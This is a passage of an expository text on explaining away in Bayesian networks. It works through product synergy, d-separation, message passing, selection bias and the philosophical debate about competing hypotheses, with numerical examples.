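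Leaving out the interaction in the more familiar logistic regression does not make R equal to 1, because that model adds terms on the log-odds scale. If the odds of an effect are 1 to 9 with neither cause and each cause multiplies them by 4, the probability of the effect is 0.10 with neither cause, 0.31 with either one alone and 0.64 with both. R is then about 0.68, so the causes explain each other away even though they don't interact in the logistic model.

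### Reasoning with signs alone

Knowing the sign of a product synergy is often enough to follow a chain of reasoning without numbers. Henrion and Druzdzel wanted expert systems to explain their conclusions to users in this way. In their example, Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, either because he is getting a cold or because there is a cat and he is allergic. He notices small paw prints on the furniture, and later hears a small dog barking in the next room.

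The barking makes a dog more likely. A dog would explain the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely, and so does an allergy attack. An allergy is then less likely to explain the sneezing, so a cold becomes more likely. Each step has a sign, and multiplying the signs gives the sign of the whole chain. Two steps are negative, one at the paw prints and one at the sneezing, so the barking raises the probability of a cold. In Henrion and Druzdzel's network, that probability is 0.52 after the sneezing, falls to about 0.27 after the paw prints, and rises to about 0.45 after the barking.

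The method uses only the signs of influences, not their sizes, so it can't determine the combined effect of two paths with opposite signs. Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues, in *Zooming in on Trade-offs in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, give the example of antibiotics, which cure typhoid fever but disturb the bacteria in the gut. Typhoid and disturbed gut bacteria both cause diarrhoea, and given diarrhoea each explains the other away. But the signs alone don't determine whether a patient on antibiotics is more or less likely to have diarrhoea. Their algorithm finds where the paths conflict and reports which influence would have to be stronger for each answer to hold.

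### A third cause that nobody has observed

Most effects have more than two causes, and usually some of them are unobserved. The original definition of product synergy dealt with this by requiring the sign to be the same for every value of the effect's other parents. That seems more than enough, because if B explains A away both when a third cause X is present and when it is absent, it should also do so when we don't know which is the case.

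Druzdzel and Henrion showed in 1993 that it need not. Their counterexample has three independent causes. In the table below, the last column is the average of the two before it, for P(X) = 0.5.

| A | B | P(effect), X present | P(effect), X absent | P(effect), X unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| yes | no | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| no | yes | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| no | no | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

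Product synergy is negative when X is present, because 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594 is less than 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. It is also negative when X is absent, because 0.99 × 0 = 0 is less than 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. But it is positive when X is unknown, because 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.297 is greater than 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25.

Suppose A and B each have a prior probability of 0.5, and we observe the effect and then confirm B. If we know that X is present, the probability of A falls from 0.56 to 0.55. If we know that X is absent, it falls from 0.86 to 0.83. If we don't know whether X is present, it rises from 0.65 to 0.66.

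The explanation is similar to the one for Harry's dog. Confirming B also explains X away, lowering its probability from 0.70 to 0.60. The effect is much stronger evidence for A when X is absent, so making X less likely makes A more likely. Confirming B therefore lowers belief in A directly but raises it through X, and in this table the second influence is slightly stronger. Knowing whether X is present removes the second influence, so neither of the separate tables shows it.

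Druzdzel and Henrion's own explanation is algebraic. Each entry in the averaged table depends on P(X), and product synergy multiplies pairs of entries, so it is a quadratic function of P(X). Writing p for P(X), the product synergy in their example is

−0.046 × p² − 0.040 × (1 − p)² + 0.274 × p × (1 − p)

The first two terms come from the separate tables. The third comes from multiplying an entry of one table by an entry of the other, such as 0.99 (both causes present, X absent) by 0.60 (both causes absent, X present). The original definition places no condition on these mixed products. The third term is zero when p is 0 or 1, but in between it can outweigh the other two, and in this example the overall sign is positive for any P(X) between about 0.13 and 0.85.

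When X is absent, A or B alone produces the effect only 20 percent of the time, but the two together almost always do. That would normally give a positive sign. The sign here is negative only because the effect never occurs without at least one of the three causes, and raising the 0.00 in the table to 0.05 would make it positive.

Their repaired definition requires the sign to hold for every probability distribution over X. To check this, we form the comparison for every pair of values of X, including the mixed pairs, and ask whether any set of weights could give the total the wrong sign. Druzdzel and Henrion prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the direction of the inference to be the same whatever the distribution of X. Several unobserved causes can be merged into one variable with a value for each combination, but this makes the check harder, and they expected to need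 heuristics for larger cases.

The averaged table, perhaps estimated from cases in which nobody recorded X, avoids this problem. It gives the right direction for a person who doesn't know X, though the direction may change if they find out. The mistake is to work out the direction separately for each value of X and assume that it also holds when X is unknown.

In a noisy-OR it does carry over. An unobserved cause X with strength v_X fails to act with probability 1 − P(X) × v_X, whether or not A and B are present. Averaging over X therefore gives another noisy-OR, with the same strengths for A and B and a larger leak:

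new leak = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − P(X) × v_X)

Product synergy still equals −(strength of A) × (strength of B) × (1 − leak), so it can't be positive. An unobserved cause gives the effect another way to occur without A or B, which weakens explaining away but never reverses it.

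## How observing an effect connects its causes in the graph

Product synergy determines how learning about one cause changes our belief in another when we know their shared effect, and calculating it requires numbers from the probability tables. In a larger network, we first ask whether learning about one variable can change our belief in another at all, given what we have observed so far. We can mostly answer this simpler question from the arrows alone.

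### Chains, common causes and colliders

When two variables are connected only through a third, the arrows can run in three ways, and Holmes's network contains all of them.

Burglary, alarm and phone call form a chain in which a burglary and a call each make the other more likely. But if Holmes already knows that the alarm sounded, the probability of a burglary is 0.42 whether or not the neighbour phones, because her call is evidence of a burglary only through being evidence that the alarm sounded.

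The earthquake is a common cause of the alarm and the radio report. The garbled report from the earlier example, which was five times as likely after an earthquake as otherwise, raises the probability of an alarm from 0.20 to 0.38. If Holmes felt the earthquake himself, the probability of an alarm is 0.83 with or without the report.

The alarm is a collider, a node where two arrows meet, here from burglary and earthquake. Observing other kinds of node can remove a dependence between their neighbours, but observing the alarm creates one between burglary and earthquake, which are otherwise independent.

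| Structure | Example | Middle node unknown | Middle node known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | burglary → alarm → phone call | ends dependent | ends independent |
| Common cause | radio report ← earthquake → alarm | ends dependent | ends independent |
| Collider | burglary → alarm ← earthquake | ends independent | ends usually dependent |

Conditioning on a variable means taking its value as given. Conditioning on the middle node removes the connection between the two outer nodes in a chain or a common cause, but creates one in a collider.

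The chain and the common cause share a pattern of independence, so passive observation alone cannot distinguish them. A collider produces a different pattern. Ambuehl and colleagues cite Verma and Pearl's 1990 result that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose parents are not linked.

### The separation rule

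Pearl extended this to paths of any length in his workshop paper on constraint propagation. To find out whether two variables can be dependent, trace every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path is blocked if either of these holds:

- It passes through an observed node that is not a collider on that path.
- It passes through a collider, and we have observed neither the collider nor any of its descendants, which are the nodes that can be reached from it by following arrows.

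If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given the observations, whatever numbers the conditional probability tables contain. A node can be a collider on one path and not on another. For example, the alarm is a collider between burglary and earthquake, but a middle node in the chain from burglary to phone call.

Charniak's household example illustrates both parts of the rule. The only path between the light and the dog's bowel trouble runs through "family out" and then "dog out", which is a collider on this path. So if Charniak has observed nothing else, seeing the light on leaves the probability of bowel trouble at 1 percent.

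Now suppose he hears barking. Barking is a descendant of "dog out", so the path opens. The barking raises the probability of bowel trouble to 2.4 percent, and seeing the light on then lowers it to 1.4 percent, because the light is evidence that the family has gone out and put the dog in the yard. If he knows for certain that the family is out, the path is blocked again, because "family out" is not a collider, and the probability is 1.1 percent whether the light is on or off.

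An open path makes dependence possible, but the probability tables determine its sign and size, and can make it zero. Varley (2024), in *A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems*, uses the example of two fair dice and their sum. Seeing one die removes no uncertainty about the other until the sum is known. It then removes about 1.9 bits on average, which is all the uncertainty that was left. (A bit is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss.) For a given sum, a high first die means a low second die. If we know the first die minus the second instead, a high first die means a high second die, even though the arrows are the same. In a noisy-OR, two causes can remain independent even after we observe the collider between them, as with Holmes's silent alarm.

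Varley uses "explains away" for cases where learning a third variable removes a dependence between two others, as happens when the third variable is their common cause. In the usual terminology, explaining away instead involves a dependence that the observation creates.

The Monty Hall problem, which Ambuehl and colleagues also trace to a collider, has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. His choice depends on both the contestant's door and the car's location, which are independent until he opens a door. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. He would have done so half the time if the car were behind door 1, but every time if it were behind door 2. The car is therefore twice as likely to be behind door 2, and switching wins with probability 2/3.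 If the contestant had picked door 2 and the host had still opened door 3, the car would more likely be behind door 1. Once door 3 is open, the contestant's choice carries information about where the car is, though it did not affect where the car was.

### Message passing between causes

Kim and Pearl's updating method, in which neighbouring nodes exchange messages, makes it possible to see where in the calculation the connection between causes arises. The alarm node's message to the burglary node contains one number for each state of "burglary". In simplified notation, the formula is

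m(b) = Σ_e π(e) × Σ_a w(a) × P(a | b, e)

The sums run over the states of the earthquake, e, and of the alarm, a. The formula has three ingredients:

- w(a) is the probability of the evidence below the alarm, such as the phone call, if the alarm is in state a (sounded or silent).
- P(a | b, e) comes from the alarm's conditional probability table.
- π(e) is the current belief in earthquake state e, based on everything except the evidence that arrives through the alarm.

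The burglary node multiplies the prior of each of its states by the matching number and rescales the results to sum to 1. Only the ratio of the two numbers matters, so w can be on any scale.

Suppose again that the neighbour is ten times as likely to phone if the alarm has sounded, so that w is 10 for "sounded" and 1 for "silent". With a burglary and no earthquake, the inner sum is 10 × 0.81 + 1 × 0.19 = 8.29. With a burglary and an earthquake, it is 9.66. The current probabilities of no earthquake and an earthquake are 0.9 and 0.1, so the weighted average is m(burglary) = 8.43. The same steps give m(no burglary) = 2.13. The message therefore multiplies the odds of a burglary by 3.95, which raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.30.

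When the radio confirms an earthquake, π assigns probability 1 to the earthquake. The alarm node's message to the burglary node becomes 9.66 for a burglary and 8.29 for none, a ratio of only 1.17, and the probability of a burglary falls to 0.11. The neighbour's call and the alarm's table are unchanged, but the alarm node has recalculated its message to one parent because of evidence about the other.

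If nobody has phoned and Holmes has no other evidence about the alarm, w is the same for both of the alarm's states, say 1. The inner sum is then P(sounded | b, e) + P(silent | b, e), which is 1 for every b and e. So the message values m(burglary) and m(no burglary) are both 1, whatever π is. News of an earthquake therefore can't change Holmes's belief in a burglary before the phone call.

π has to leave out the evidence that arrives through the alarm. The neighbour's call raises the probability of an earthquake to 0.30 as well. If the alarm node used this figure in its message about burglary, the call would count twice, once as evidence of an alarm and once as evidence of a rival explanation for it. The probability of a burglary would then come out at 0.21 instead of 0.30. Pearl was answering a common worry of the time, that nodes passing beliefs back and forth would reinforce each other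 in endless loops. Each link in his scheme carries separate messages up and down, based on separate sets of evidence, so a change spreads outwards through the network and stops at its edges. This holds only if there is at most one path between any two nodes. Networks with loops need other methods, which can be far more expensive.

### Unreliable evidence about the effect

Observing whether the neighbour calls opens the path between burglary and earthquake, because the call is a descendant of the alarm. How learning about one cause then changes the probability of the other depends on whether the evidence is for or against the alarm having sounded, and on how strong it is.

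Let L be the likelihood ratio of the evidence, its probability if the alarm sounded divided by its probability if it did not. Besides the phone call, consider a neighbour who was home all afternoon and says she heard nothing. Suppose she is a fifth as likely to say this when the alarm has sounded as when it has not.

| What Holmes knows about the alarm | L | P(burglary) | After confirming an earthquake | After ruling one out |
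|---|---|---|---|---|
| It certainly sounded | infinite | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| The neighbour phones to report it | 10 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The neighbour heard nothing | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.068 | 0.039 |
| It was certainly silent | 0 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

In the fourth row, confirming an earthquake makes a burglary *more* likely. The neighbour's statement counted against a burglary because a burglar would probably have set off the alarm. But if there was an earthquake, the alarm probably sounded anyway and she missed it. Her statement is then weaker evidence against a burglary, so the probability of a burglary rises part of the way back towards its prior.

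Druzdzel and Henrion proved that this pattern holds for every noisy-OR. Evidence in favour of the effect produces explaining away, and inconclusive evidence against it makes the causes support each other. To see why, write S₁ for the product synergy when the effect is present and S₀ for the product synergy when it is absent. If the effect has probability q in some row of its table, the evidence has a probability proportional to 1 + (L − 1) × q in that row. Comparing these values in the same way as before, and simplifying, gives an expression with the same sign as the change in belief:

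(L − 1) × (L × S₁ − S₀)

In a noisy-OR, S₀ is zero and S₁ is negative, which leaves (L − 1) × L × S₁. This product is negative when L is above 1 and positive when L is between 0 and 1. It is zero at L = 1, where there is no evidence, and at L = 0, where the effect is certainly absent.

For other tables the expression can change sign at one more value of L, so an unreliable report can have a different effect from a reliable one. In the baseball example, S₁ is −0.025 and S₀ is −0.275, so the sign changes at L = 11, and rain explains away spin only when the evidence favours an error by more than 11 to 1. If a fielder has certainly made an error, rain slightly lowers the probability that the ball had spin, from 0.72 to 0.70. But if a spectator has only a vague report of an error, three times as likely if there was one as if there wasn't, rain raises the probability of spin from 0.58 to 0.60.

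Druzdzel and Henrion show that if additive synergy has the same sign as S₁, any evidence in favour of the effect moves belief in the same direction as certainty that the effect occurred. The alarm example meets this condition because both values are −0.608. The fielding error example does not, because its additive synergy is positive and its S₁ is negative.

### Selection bias

The path through a collider also opens when a researcher studies only cases in which the effect occurred. As *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* explains, selecting people into a sample amounts to conditioning on a collider if both variables under study affect who is selected. The researcher may not notice, since the collider is often missing from the data. For example, a hospital's records have no column for whether someone has been to the hospital, because everyone in them has.

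The classic warning is from *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946) by Joseph Berkson, a medical statistician at the Mayo Clinic. Berkson considered diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gall bladder. Some doctors of the time thought the two were connected and removed gall bladders to treat diabetes. Downey, in *Jumping to Conclusions*, works through a simplified version. In a population of one million, 1 percent have diabetes and 3 percent have cholecystitis, and the conditions are unrelated. Each condition gives a person a 5 percent chance of appearing in the hospital sample. The chance is 9.75 percent for people with both and 1 percent for people with neither.

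| | People | Chance of being in the sample | Expected number in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 300 | 9.75% | 29 |
| Diabetes only | 9,700 | 5% | 485 |
| Cholecystitis only | 29,700 | 5% | 1,485 |
| Neither | 960,300 | 1% | 9,603 |

In the population, 3 percent of people have cholecystitis whether or not they are diabetic. In the hospital sample, 5.7 percent of diabetics (29 of 514) and 13.4 percent of everyone else (1,485 of 11,088) have it.

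A doctor on the ward can use these figures safely. If she knows only that a patient has been admitted, his chance of cholecystitis is 13.1 percent. If she learns that he is diabetic, the chance falls to 5.7 percent, because diabetes may be why he was admitted. This is explaining away, and the inference is correct for a person known to have been admitted. Selection bias is the mistake of treating the same two percentages as facts about the population and concluding, for example, that diabetes protects the gall bladder. Holmes would make the same mistake if he went through a year of alarm call-outs, noticed that few of the earthquake days had burglaries, and concluded that earthquakes deter burglars.

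Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023), in *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, give an example with a larger distortion. Gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated among 10,000 invented patients, but among the 1,427 who attend the rheumatology clinic, those with gout are only 0.11 times as likely to have rheumatoid arthritis as those without. A researcher who doesn't restrict the study to the clinic, but requires a joint fluid test to confirm each case of gout, will still end up mostly with clinic patients, because rheumatologists do most of these tests. This brings the bias back, because the test is a descendant of clinic attendance and the separation rule also covers a collider's descendants.

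Weiskopf and colleagues conclude that doctors should not test patients with gout differently, because gout does not actually protect against rheumatoid arthritis. That is right for patients in general, but in their example a gout diagnosis does make rheumatoid arthritis less likely for someone known only to be attending the clinic. A rheumatologist could reasonably take that into account.

Selection can also make two variables positively associated. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes interviews that Sackett published in 1979. In random samples of the general population, the odds of a disease affecting movement were about the same for people with and without respiratory disease, with an odds ratio of 1.06. Among those who had recently been in hospital, the ratio was 4.06. Catalog of Bias says this is because people with both diseases were more likely to be hospitalised. That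 can't be the whole explanation, because people with both conditions also have the highest chance of admission in Downey's example, where the association is negative.

For two yes-or-no variables, the odds ratio in the sample is the odds ratio in the population multiplied by R, the ratio of likelihoods introduced earlier, with "in the sample" as the effect. In Downey's example, R is (0.0975 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.39. Sackett's figures imply an R of about 3.8, so having both diseases must have multiplied the chance of a hospital stay by much more than the product of their separate multipliers.

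Selecting on an effect can also make variables that are positively correlated in the whole population negatively correlated in the selected group. Downey examined the verbal and maths scores of about 1,400 Americans who had taken the SAT, a university entrance test. The correlation between the scores was 0.73. Among the 95 people with a combined score of at least 1,320, which an elite university might require, it was about −0.34.

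Writers often use the same name for explaining away, which is a valid inference, and for a statistical error. Ambuehl and colleagues call explaining away a special case of "collider bias", although Holmes's reasoning is not biased. *CausalDriveBench (2026)*, a benchmark for AI driving models, describes conditioning on a collider as "creating apparent statistical dependence where no causal link exists". There is no causal link, but the dependence is real once the effect is known.

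Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, say that explaining away is "also known as" selection bias or Berkson's paradox, but their test questions treat explaining away and selection bias differently. One question in the explaining-away task asks whether, among famous people, the attractive ones are more likely to be talented. The correlation within that group answers it. A question in a separate collider-bias task gives the correlation between respiratory problems and broken bones among hospital patients, then asks whether one affects the other. A model has to recognise that the correlation among patients doesn't show a causal effect.

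## Competing hypotheses that could both be true

A burglary and an earthquake are competing explanations of Holmes's alarm, although both could happen on the same afternoon. Philosophers of science have tried to work out what makes such explanations compete, mainly because of inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever competing hypothesis would best explain the evidence. Anyone who reasons this way has to know which hypotheses compete.

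### Harman's detective

In *Competition for Evidential Support*, Harman (1989) imagined a detective, Dan, investigating Albert's death. Someone may have strangled or poisoned Albert, and he may have died because his heart stopped or because his brain ran out of oxygen. Dan treats strangling and poisoning as competitors, so he accepts poisoning only if it explains the bruises, the skin colour and the broken glass better than strangling does. But he doesn't need poisoning to explain the evidence better than heart failure does, because poison may have killed Albert by stopping his heart.

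Hypotheses can compete without contradicting each other. Although elliptical and circular planetary orbits are incompatible, Albert could have been both poisoned and strangled. A killer could have poisoned him and then strangled him to make sure, so that either would have killed him at the same moment. The poisoning could even have caused his death by leading someone else to strangle him.

The philosopher Peter Lipton, a prominent defender of inference to the best explanation, held that we need to choose only between competing explanations, which he took to be incompatible. Schupbach (2019), in *Conjunctive Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation*, objects that this excludes Lipton's own favourite example. In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis asked why childbed fever killed three times as many women in one ward of a Vienna hospital as in another. He considered three explanations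 that could all have been true: the women's position during delivery, the frightening sight of a priest on his way to give last rites, and infection from the hands of medical students who had been doing autopsies.

Harman also considered a suggestion from the philosopher Paul Thagard that hypotheses compete when they are unlikely to be true together. He saw a problem whether or not "unlikely" takes the evidence into account. Before we consider the evidence, almost any two specific claims are unlikely to be true together, so almost everything would compete. If we do consider the evidence, we need the probabilities of the hypotheses given that evidence. Harman thought that people arrive at these by comparing competing explanations, so they would already need to know which hypotheses compete.

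Explaining away avoids the first problem because it requires only that the combination be less probable, given the evidence, than it would be if the two hypotheses were independent, even if the combination is not improbable. In Holmes's case, the two hypotheses compete after the alarm because the probability of both a burglary and an earthquake is 0.049, whereas it would be 0.42 × 0.42, or about 0.18, if they were still independent.

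The circularity is harder to dismiss, since a Bayesian network can't be built without probabilities. But those probabilities are different from the ones the network is used to calculate. Holmes needs to know how common burglaries are and how reliable his alarm is, and he can estimate both without first deciding whether burglaries compete with earthquakes. Harman's worry is more serious in historical or scientific cases, where nobody has such frequencies.

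Harman's own tentative answer was that two hypotheses compete if using one to "fill out" the other would turn it into a different explanation. Heart failure fills out the poisoning story by adding how the poison worked. Adding a second killer, provoked by the poisoning, would make it a different story. He could not say how to tell the two cases apart in general. A Bayesian network distinguishes them by its arrows. If poison kills by stopping the heart, then poisoning, heart failure and death form a chain, and heart failure makes poisoning more probable. Poisoning and strangling are instead both parents of death, which is a collider. This helps only someone who knows which arrows to draw, and Dan may not know how the poison works.

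### One variable or two

A single variable with the states burglary, earthquake and neither misrepresents Holmes's situation, in which both could have happened. Such a variable is correct when the options exclude each other, as blood groups do. Some topic models, which sort the words of a text by subject, likewise allow each occurrence of a word only one sense.

Schupbach and Glass (2017), in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity*, describe how to turn a model with separate variables for each hypothesis into the nearest model in which the hypotheses are mutually exclusive. They keep the probability that at least one hypothesis is true, and shrink both priors by the same factor so that they add up to that probability. In the Holmes example, the probability of at least one event is 0.19, so the burglary and the earthquake each get a prior of 0.095 instead of 0.10. The probability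 of an alarm is still 0.81 with either event and 0.05 with neither.

Suppose that Holmes later finds muddy footprints, which are 100 times as likely if there was a burglary, and cracked plaster, which is 100 times as likely if there was an earthquake. The two models then give these probabilities of a burglary:

| What Holmes knows | Separate variables | One exclusive variable |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounded | 0.42 | 0.40 |
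| The alarm sounded and there was an earthquake | 0.12 | 0 |
| The alarm sounded and there was no earthquake | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| The alarm sounded, and he has found footprints and cracks | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The models nearly agree until there is good evidence that both the burglary and the earthquake happened. In the last row, the model with separate variables gives a probability of 0.87 that both did. The exclusive model has no state for that, so it can only divide the probability between the two, and further evidence for one lowers the probability of the other. Once Holmes is certain of the earthquake, the probability of a burglary in the exclusive model stays at zero however many footprints he finds.

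### Direct and indirect competition

Schupbach and Glass argue that competition comes in degrees and has two possible sources. Hypotheses compete directly when each counts against the other even without the evidence. If Smith and Jones are sworn enemies, a detective will doubt that they carried out a robbery together, though they could have. Hypotheses compete indirectly when each weakens the support that the evidence gives the other, as in Holmes's case.

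To measure the total, they compare how probable each hypothesis is when the other is false and when it is true, with the evidence E known in both cases. They take the logarithm of each ratio and average the two:

Comp(A, B) = ½ × { log [P(A | E, not B) / P(A | E, B)] + log [P(B | E, not A) / P(B | E, A)] }

The result is positive if the hypotheses compete, negative if they support each other, and zero if neither makes a difference to the other. The same formula without E measures direct competition. For indirect competition, Schupbach and Glass compare E's likelihood ratio for one hypothesis when the other is unknown with its ratio when the other is true. They again take logarithms and average over the two hypotheses. They prove that direct and indirect competition add up to the total.

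Holmes's burglary and earthquake are independent before the alarm, so direct competition is zero. The alarm favours a burglary by a factor of about 6.5 when he doesn't know whether there was an earthquake, but by only 1.19 when he knows there was one. The factors are the same for the earthquake, so indirect competition is log(6.5 / 1.19), or about 1.7 with natural logarithms. Total competition is also 1.7, because after the alarm a burglary is about five and a half times as probable without an earthquake as with one (0.64 against 0.12).

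If the hypotheses are related from the start, the indirect measure doesn't depend on the evidence alone. P(E | A) then partly reflects what A implies about B. A condition that Glass proved in *Can Evidence for Design be Explained Away?* (2012) separates the two sources more cleanly. The hypotheses compete if and only if

log R + log D < 0

R is the ratio of likelihoods whose numerator and denominator give the product synergy. D depends only on how the hypotheses are related before the evidence:

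D = [P(A | B) × P(not A | not B)] / [P(A | not B) × P(not A | B)]

This is the odds ratio between A and B. It is 1 if they are independent, below 1 if each makes the other less likely, and above 1 if each makes the other more likely. The condition therefore extends the earlier test for independent causes to correlated ones, using the same multiplication as for two diseases in a hospital sample.

R and D can point in opposite directions when the evidence makes two hypotheses compete that normally support each other. In one of Schupbach's examples, the burglars Moriarty and Smith usually work together, so D is well above 1. They would never knowingly rob Bob, the police chief. Moriarty knows which house is Bob's but not what Bob does for a living, and Smith knows Bob's job but not his address. When someone burgles Bob's house, the detective should suspect that only one of them was there, because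 together they would have realised whose house it was.

Schupbach and Glass also show how competition grows as each hypothesis becomes better able to account for the evidence alone. In their example, A and B are independent and each has a prior of 0.1. The evidence has a probability of 0.8 if both are true and 0.08 if neither is. They vary its probability when exactly one is true:

| Probability of the evidence with one hypothesis alone | P(A) after the evidence | P(A) after also confirming B |
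|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 0.253 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

In the first two rows, neither hypothesis makes the evidence more probable on its own, so confirming B makes A more probable. The hypotheses begin to compete when the probability in the first column exceeds about 0.25, the point where its square passes 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064. In the last row, either hypothesis accounts for the evidence as well as both together, so confirming B returns A to its prior.

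A positive relation between the hypotheses can cancel this competition. With the first column fixed at 0.5, R is 0.064 / 0.25 = 0.256, so the hypotheses stop competing when D reaches 1 / 0.256, or about 3.9. If B has a probability of 0.10 when A is false, D reaches this value once B's probability is about 0.30 when A is true.

### How often an exclusive model goes wrong

Many philosophers treat competing hypotheses as mutually exclusive simply because it makes their models easier to work with. Schupbach and Glass ran computer simulations to find out how much this assumption matters. They measured direct competition on a scale from −1, where each hypothesis entails the other, to 1, where the two are mutually exclusive. At 0.5, each hypothesis is on average three times as probable if the other is false as if it is true.

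For each value they tested on this scale, they generated ten million random cases. The priors and likelihoods varied, but the evidence was always least probable when neither hypothesis was true and most probable when both were. They then converted each case into its exclusive counterpart and checked whether the most probable hypothesis was the same as in the correct model.

It did so more than 97 percent of the time when direct competition was above about 0.5, and close to 90 percent or more whenever direct competition was positive. Accuracy fell to 70 percent as direct competition approached −1, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. Errors there matter less because two hypotheses that entail each other are true or false together, so someone who picks the slightly less probable one still picks a true hypothesis whenever the other is true.

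The exclusive model did much worse at finding every hypothesis that was more likely true than false. Schupbach and Glass took all the hypotheses with a posterior above 0.5 in the correct model and calculated the share that the exclusive model identified. The share was already below 75 percent when direct competition was 0.3, and it fell to 35 percent near −1. An exclusive model names only one hypothesis per case, so it must miss one whenever both are probable. These percentages are averages over randomly generated problems, so they don't measure how often scientists make this mistake, but they show that it can be common even among hypotheses that count against each other.

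### Asteroid impact and volcanism

About 66 million years ago, a mass extinction ended the age of the dinosaurs. Many scientists attribute it to an asteroid impact. They point to unusually high levels of iridium, a metal that is rare on Earth but common in meteorites, and to the Chicxulub crater in Mexico, whose debris is spread around the world in a pattern that depends on distance from the crater. Others think the huge volcanic eruptions that formed the Deccan Traps in India also contributed.

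Schupbach and Glass see no reason to think that an impact makes eruptions less likely, so they conclude that the two hypotheses can compete only through the evidence. They read the scientists' arguments as claims about the two terms in Glass's condition. Peter Schulte and colleagues argued in 2010 that the impact accounts for the relevant evidence on its own, so volcanism isn't needed. Several groups disputed this in replies that year. David Archibald and colleagues, for example, wrote that the patterns of extinction and survival were too varied for a single cause. In Schupbach and Glass's terms, the critics were claiming that the evidence is much more probable with both causes than with an impact alone.

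That claim, even if correct, does not show that the hypotheses don't compete. R can be written as a comparison between two factors:

R = [P(E | impact, volcanism) / P(E | impact alone)] ÷ [P(E | volcanism alone) / P(E | neither)]

Suppose that volcanism makes the evidence three times as probable if there was an impact, and ten times as probable if there wasn't. Then R is 0.3, and the causes compete if they are independent. But the evidence still supports volcanism after we accept the impact. If the prior probability of volcanism is 0.1, the evidence raises it to 0.53 without an impact and to 0.25 with one. So the critics could be right that the evidence supports volcanism, even if Schulte and colleagues are right that the impact weakens the case for it.

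In 2015 Paul Renne and colleagues made an argument about D instead. They reported that the Deccan eruptions changed character within about 50,000 years of the impact, and suggested that seismic energy from the impact caused the change. If an impact makes massive eruptions more likely, D is above 1, and the two hypotheses may support each other overall.

The comparison with Holmes's case is imperfect. Holmes doesn't know whether there was a burglary, but geologists know from the Deccan lava that the eruptions happened, and they mostly dispute how much the eruptions contributed to the extinction. One could therefore restate the hypotheses as "the impact was the primary cause" and "volcanism was the primary cause", which exclude each other. Schupbach and Glass reject this restatement because a hypothesis about the primary cause of the extinction already implies that the extinction happened.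 Each restated hypothesis therefore accounts for the extinction perfectly, and we can no longer compare how well an impact or an eruption would account for it. They add that the original, compatible hypotheses still compete, whatever we say about the restated ones.

### Henderson's case for exclusive rivals

Henderson (2022), in *On the Mutual Exclusivity of Competing Hypotheses*, defends the exclusive view in a different way. She thinks that scientists compare theories at several levels, and that rivals that seem compatible at one level are mutually exclusive at a higher one. In the extinction debate, one general theory has a single arrow, from impact to extinction, and its rival adds a second, from volcanism to extinction. Only one of these causal structures can be right.

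The graph with two arrows seems to include the graph with one as a special case, since both give the same probabilities if we set the strength of volcanism to zero. If so, the theory with one cause entails the theory with two. A claim can never be more probable than something it entails, so no evidence could make the simpler theory the more probable one, although scientists often prefer simpler theories.

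Henderson replies that we shouldn't identify a theory with the set of probability distributions it can produce. In one theory she uses as an example, the rate of a chemical reaction depends only on the concentration of a substance. Another theory adds a term for the square of the concentration. If the second theory meant only that the rate follows some curve of this form, it would include every straight line, as the philosopher Bengt Autzen objected. Henderson takes the second theory to mean that a second kind of reaction can occur in the system, even if its contribution is too small to detect. Under the simpler theory, that reaction cannot occur.

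Treating the theories as exclusive lets Bayes' rule favour the simpler one. Henderson's other historical example is spontaneous generation, the belief that living things can arise from dead matter as well as from parents. Suppose ten sealed flasks of broth stay lifeless. If only parents can produce life, this result was certain. If spontaneous generation also occurs, with unknown probability w in each flask, the chance of this result is (1 − w)¹⁰. Averaged evenly over all values of w from 0 to 1, this is 1/11. The flasks therefore favour the simpler theory by 11 to 1, even though the other theory fits just as well when w is zero. A single flask containing life would have ruled out the simpler theory, provided the seal was good.

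Henderson's argument works for theories about which causes can produce an effect. It doesn't make a burglary and an earthquake exclusive, because they are two variables in one graph, not two graphs. The four rows of Holmes's joint table are exclusive alternatives, so "burglary only" and "earthquake only" can't both be true. But the table also has a row for both events, and the probability of a burglary includes that row. The two sides are mostly analysing different pairs of hypotheses, even in the extinction debate, where Henderson compares "impact" with "impact with volcanism" and Schupbach and Glass compare "impact" with "volcanism".

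### When two causes explain better than one

Schupbach and Glass draw out a consequence of Henderson's view in their introduction to *Conjunctive Explanations*, a 2023 collection that includes her essay. If rivals always exclude each other at some level, it can never be reasonable to accept two competing explanations together. Another of Schupbach's burglar stories is a counterexample, at least as he and Glass understand competition.

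This time Moriarty and Smith are enemies, and between them they commit most of the burglaries in town. For any burgled house, the prior probability is 0.45 that Moriarty acted alone, 0.45 that Smith did, 0.005 that both were involved and 0.095 that neither was. Moriarty's sign is a pendant with an "M" on it, and Smith's is a flooded house. Each man leaves his sign in 97.5 percent of his burglaries, and the same sign appears in one in a thousand burglaries that man had no part in. The police find a burgled house with a pendant and a flood.

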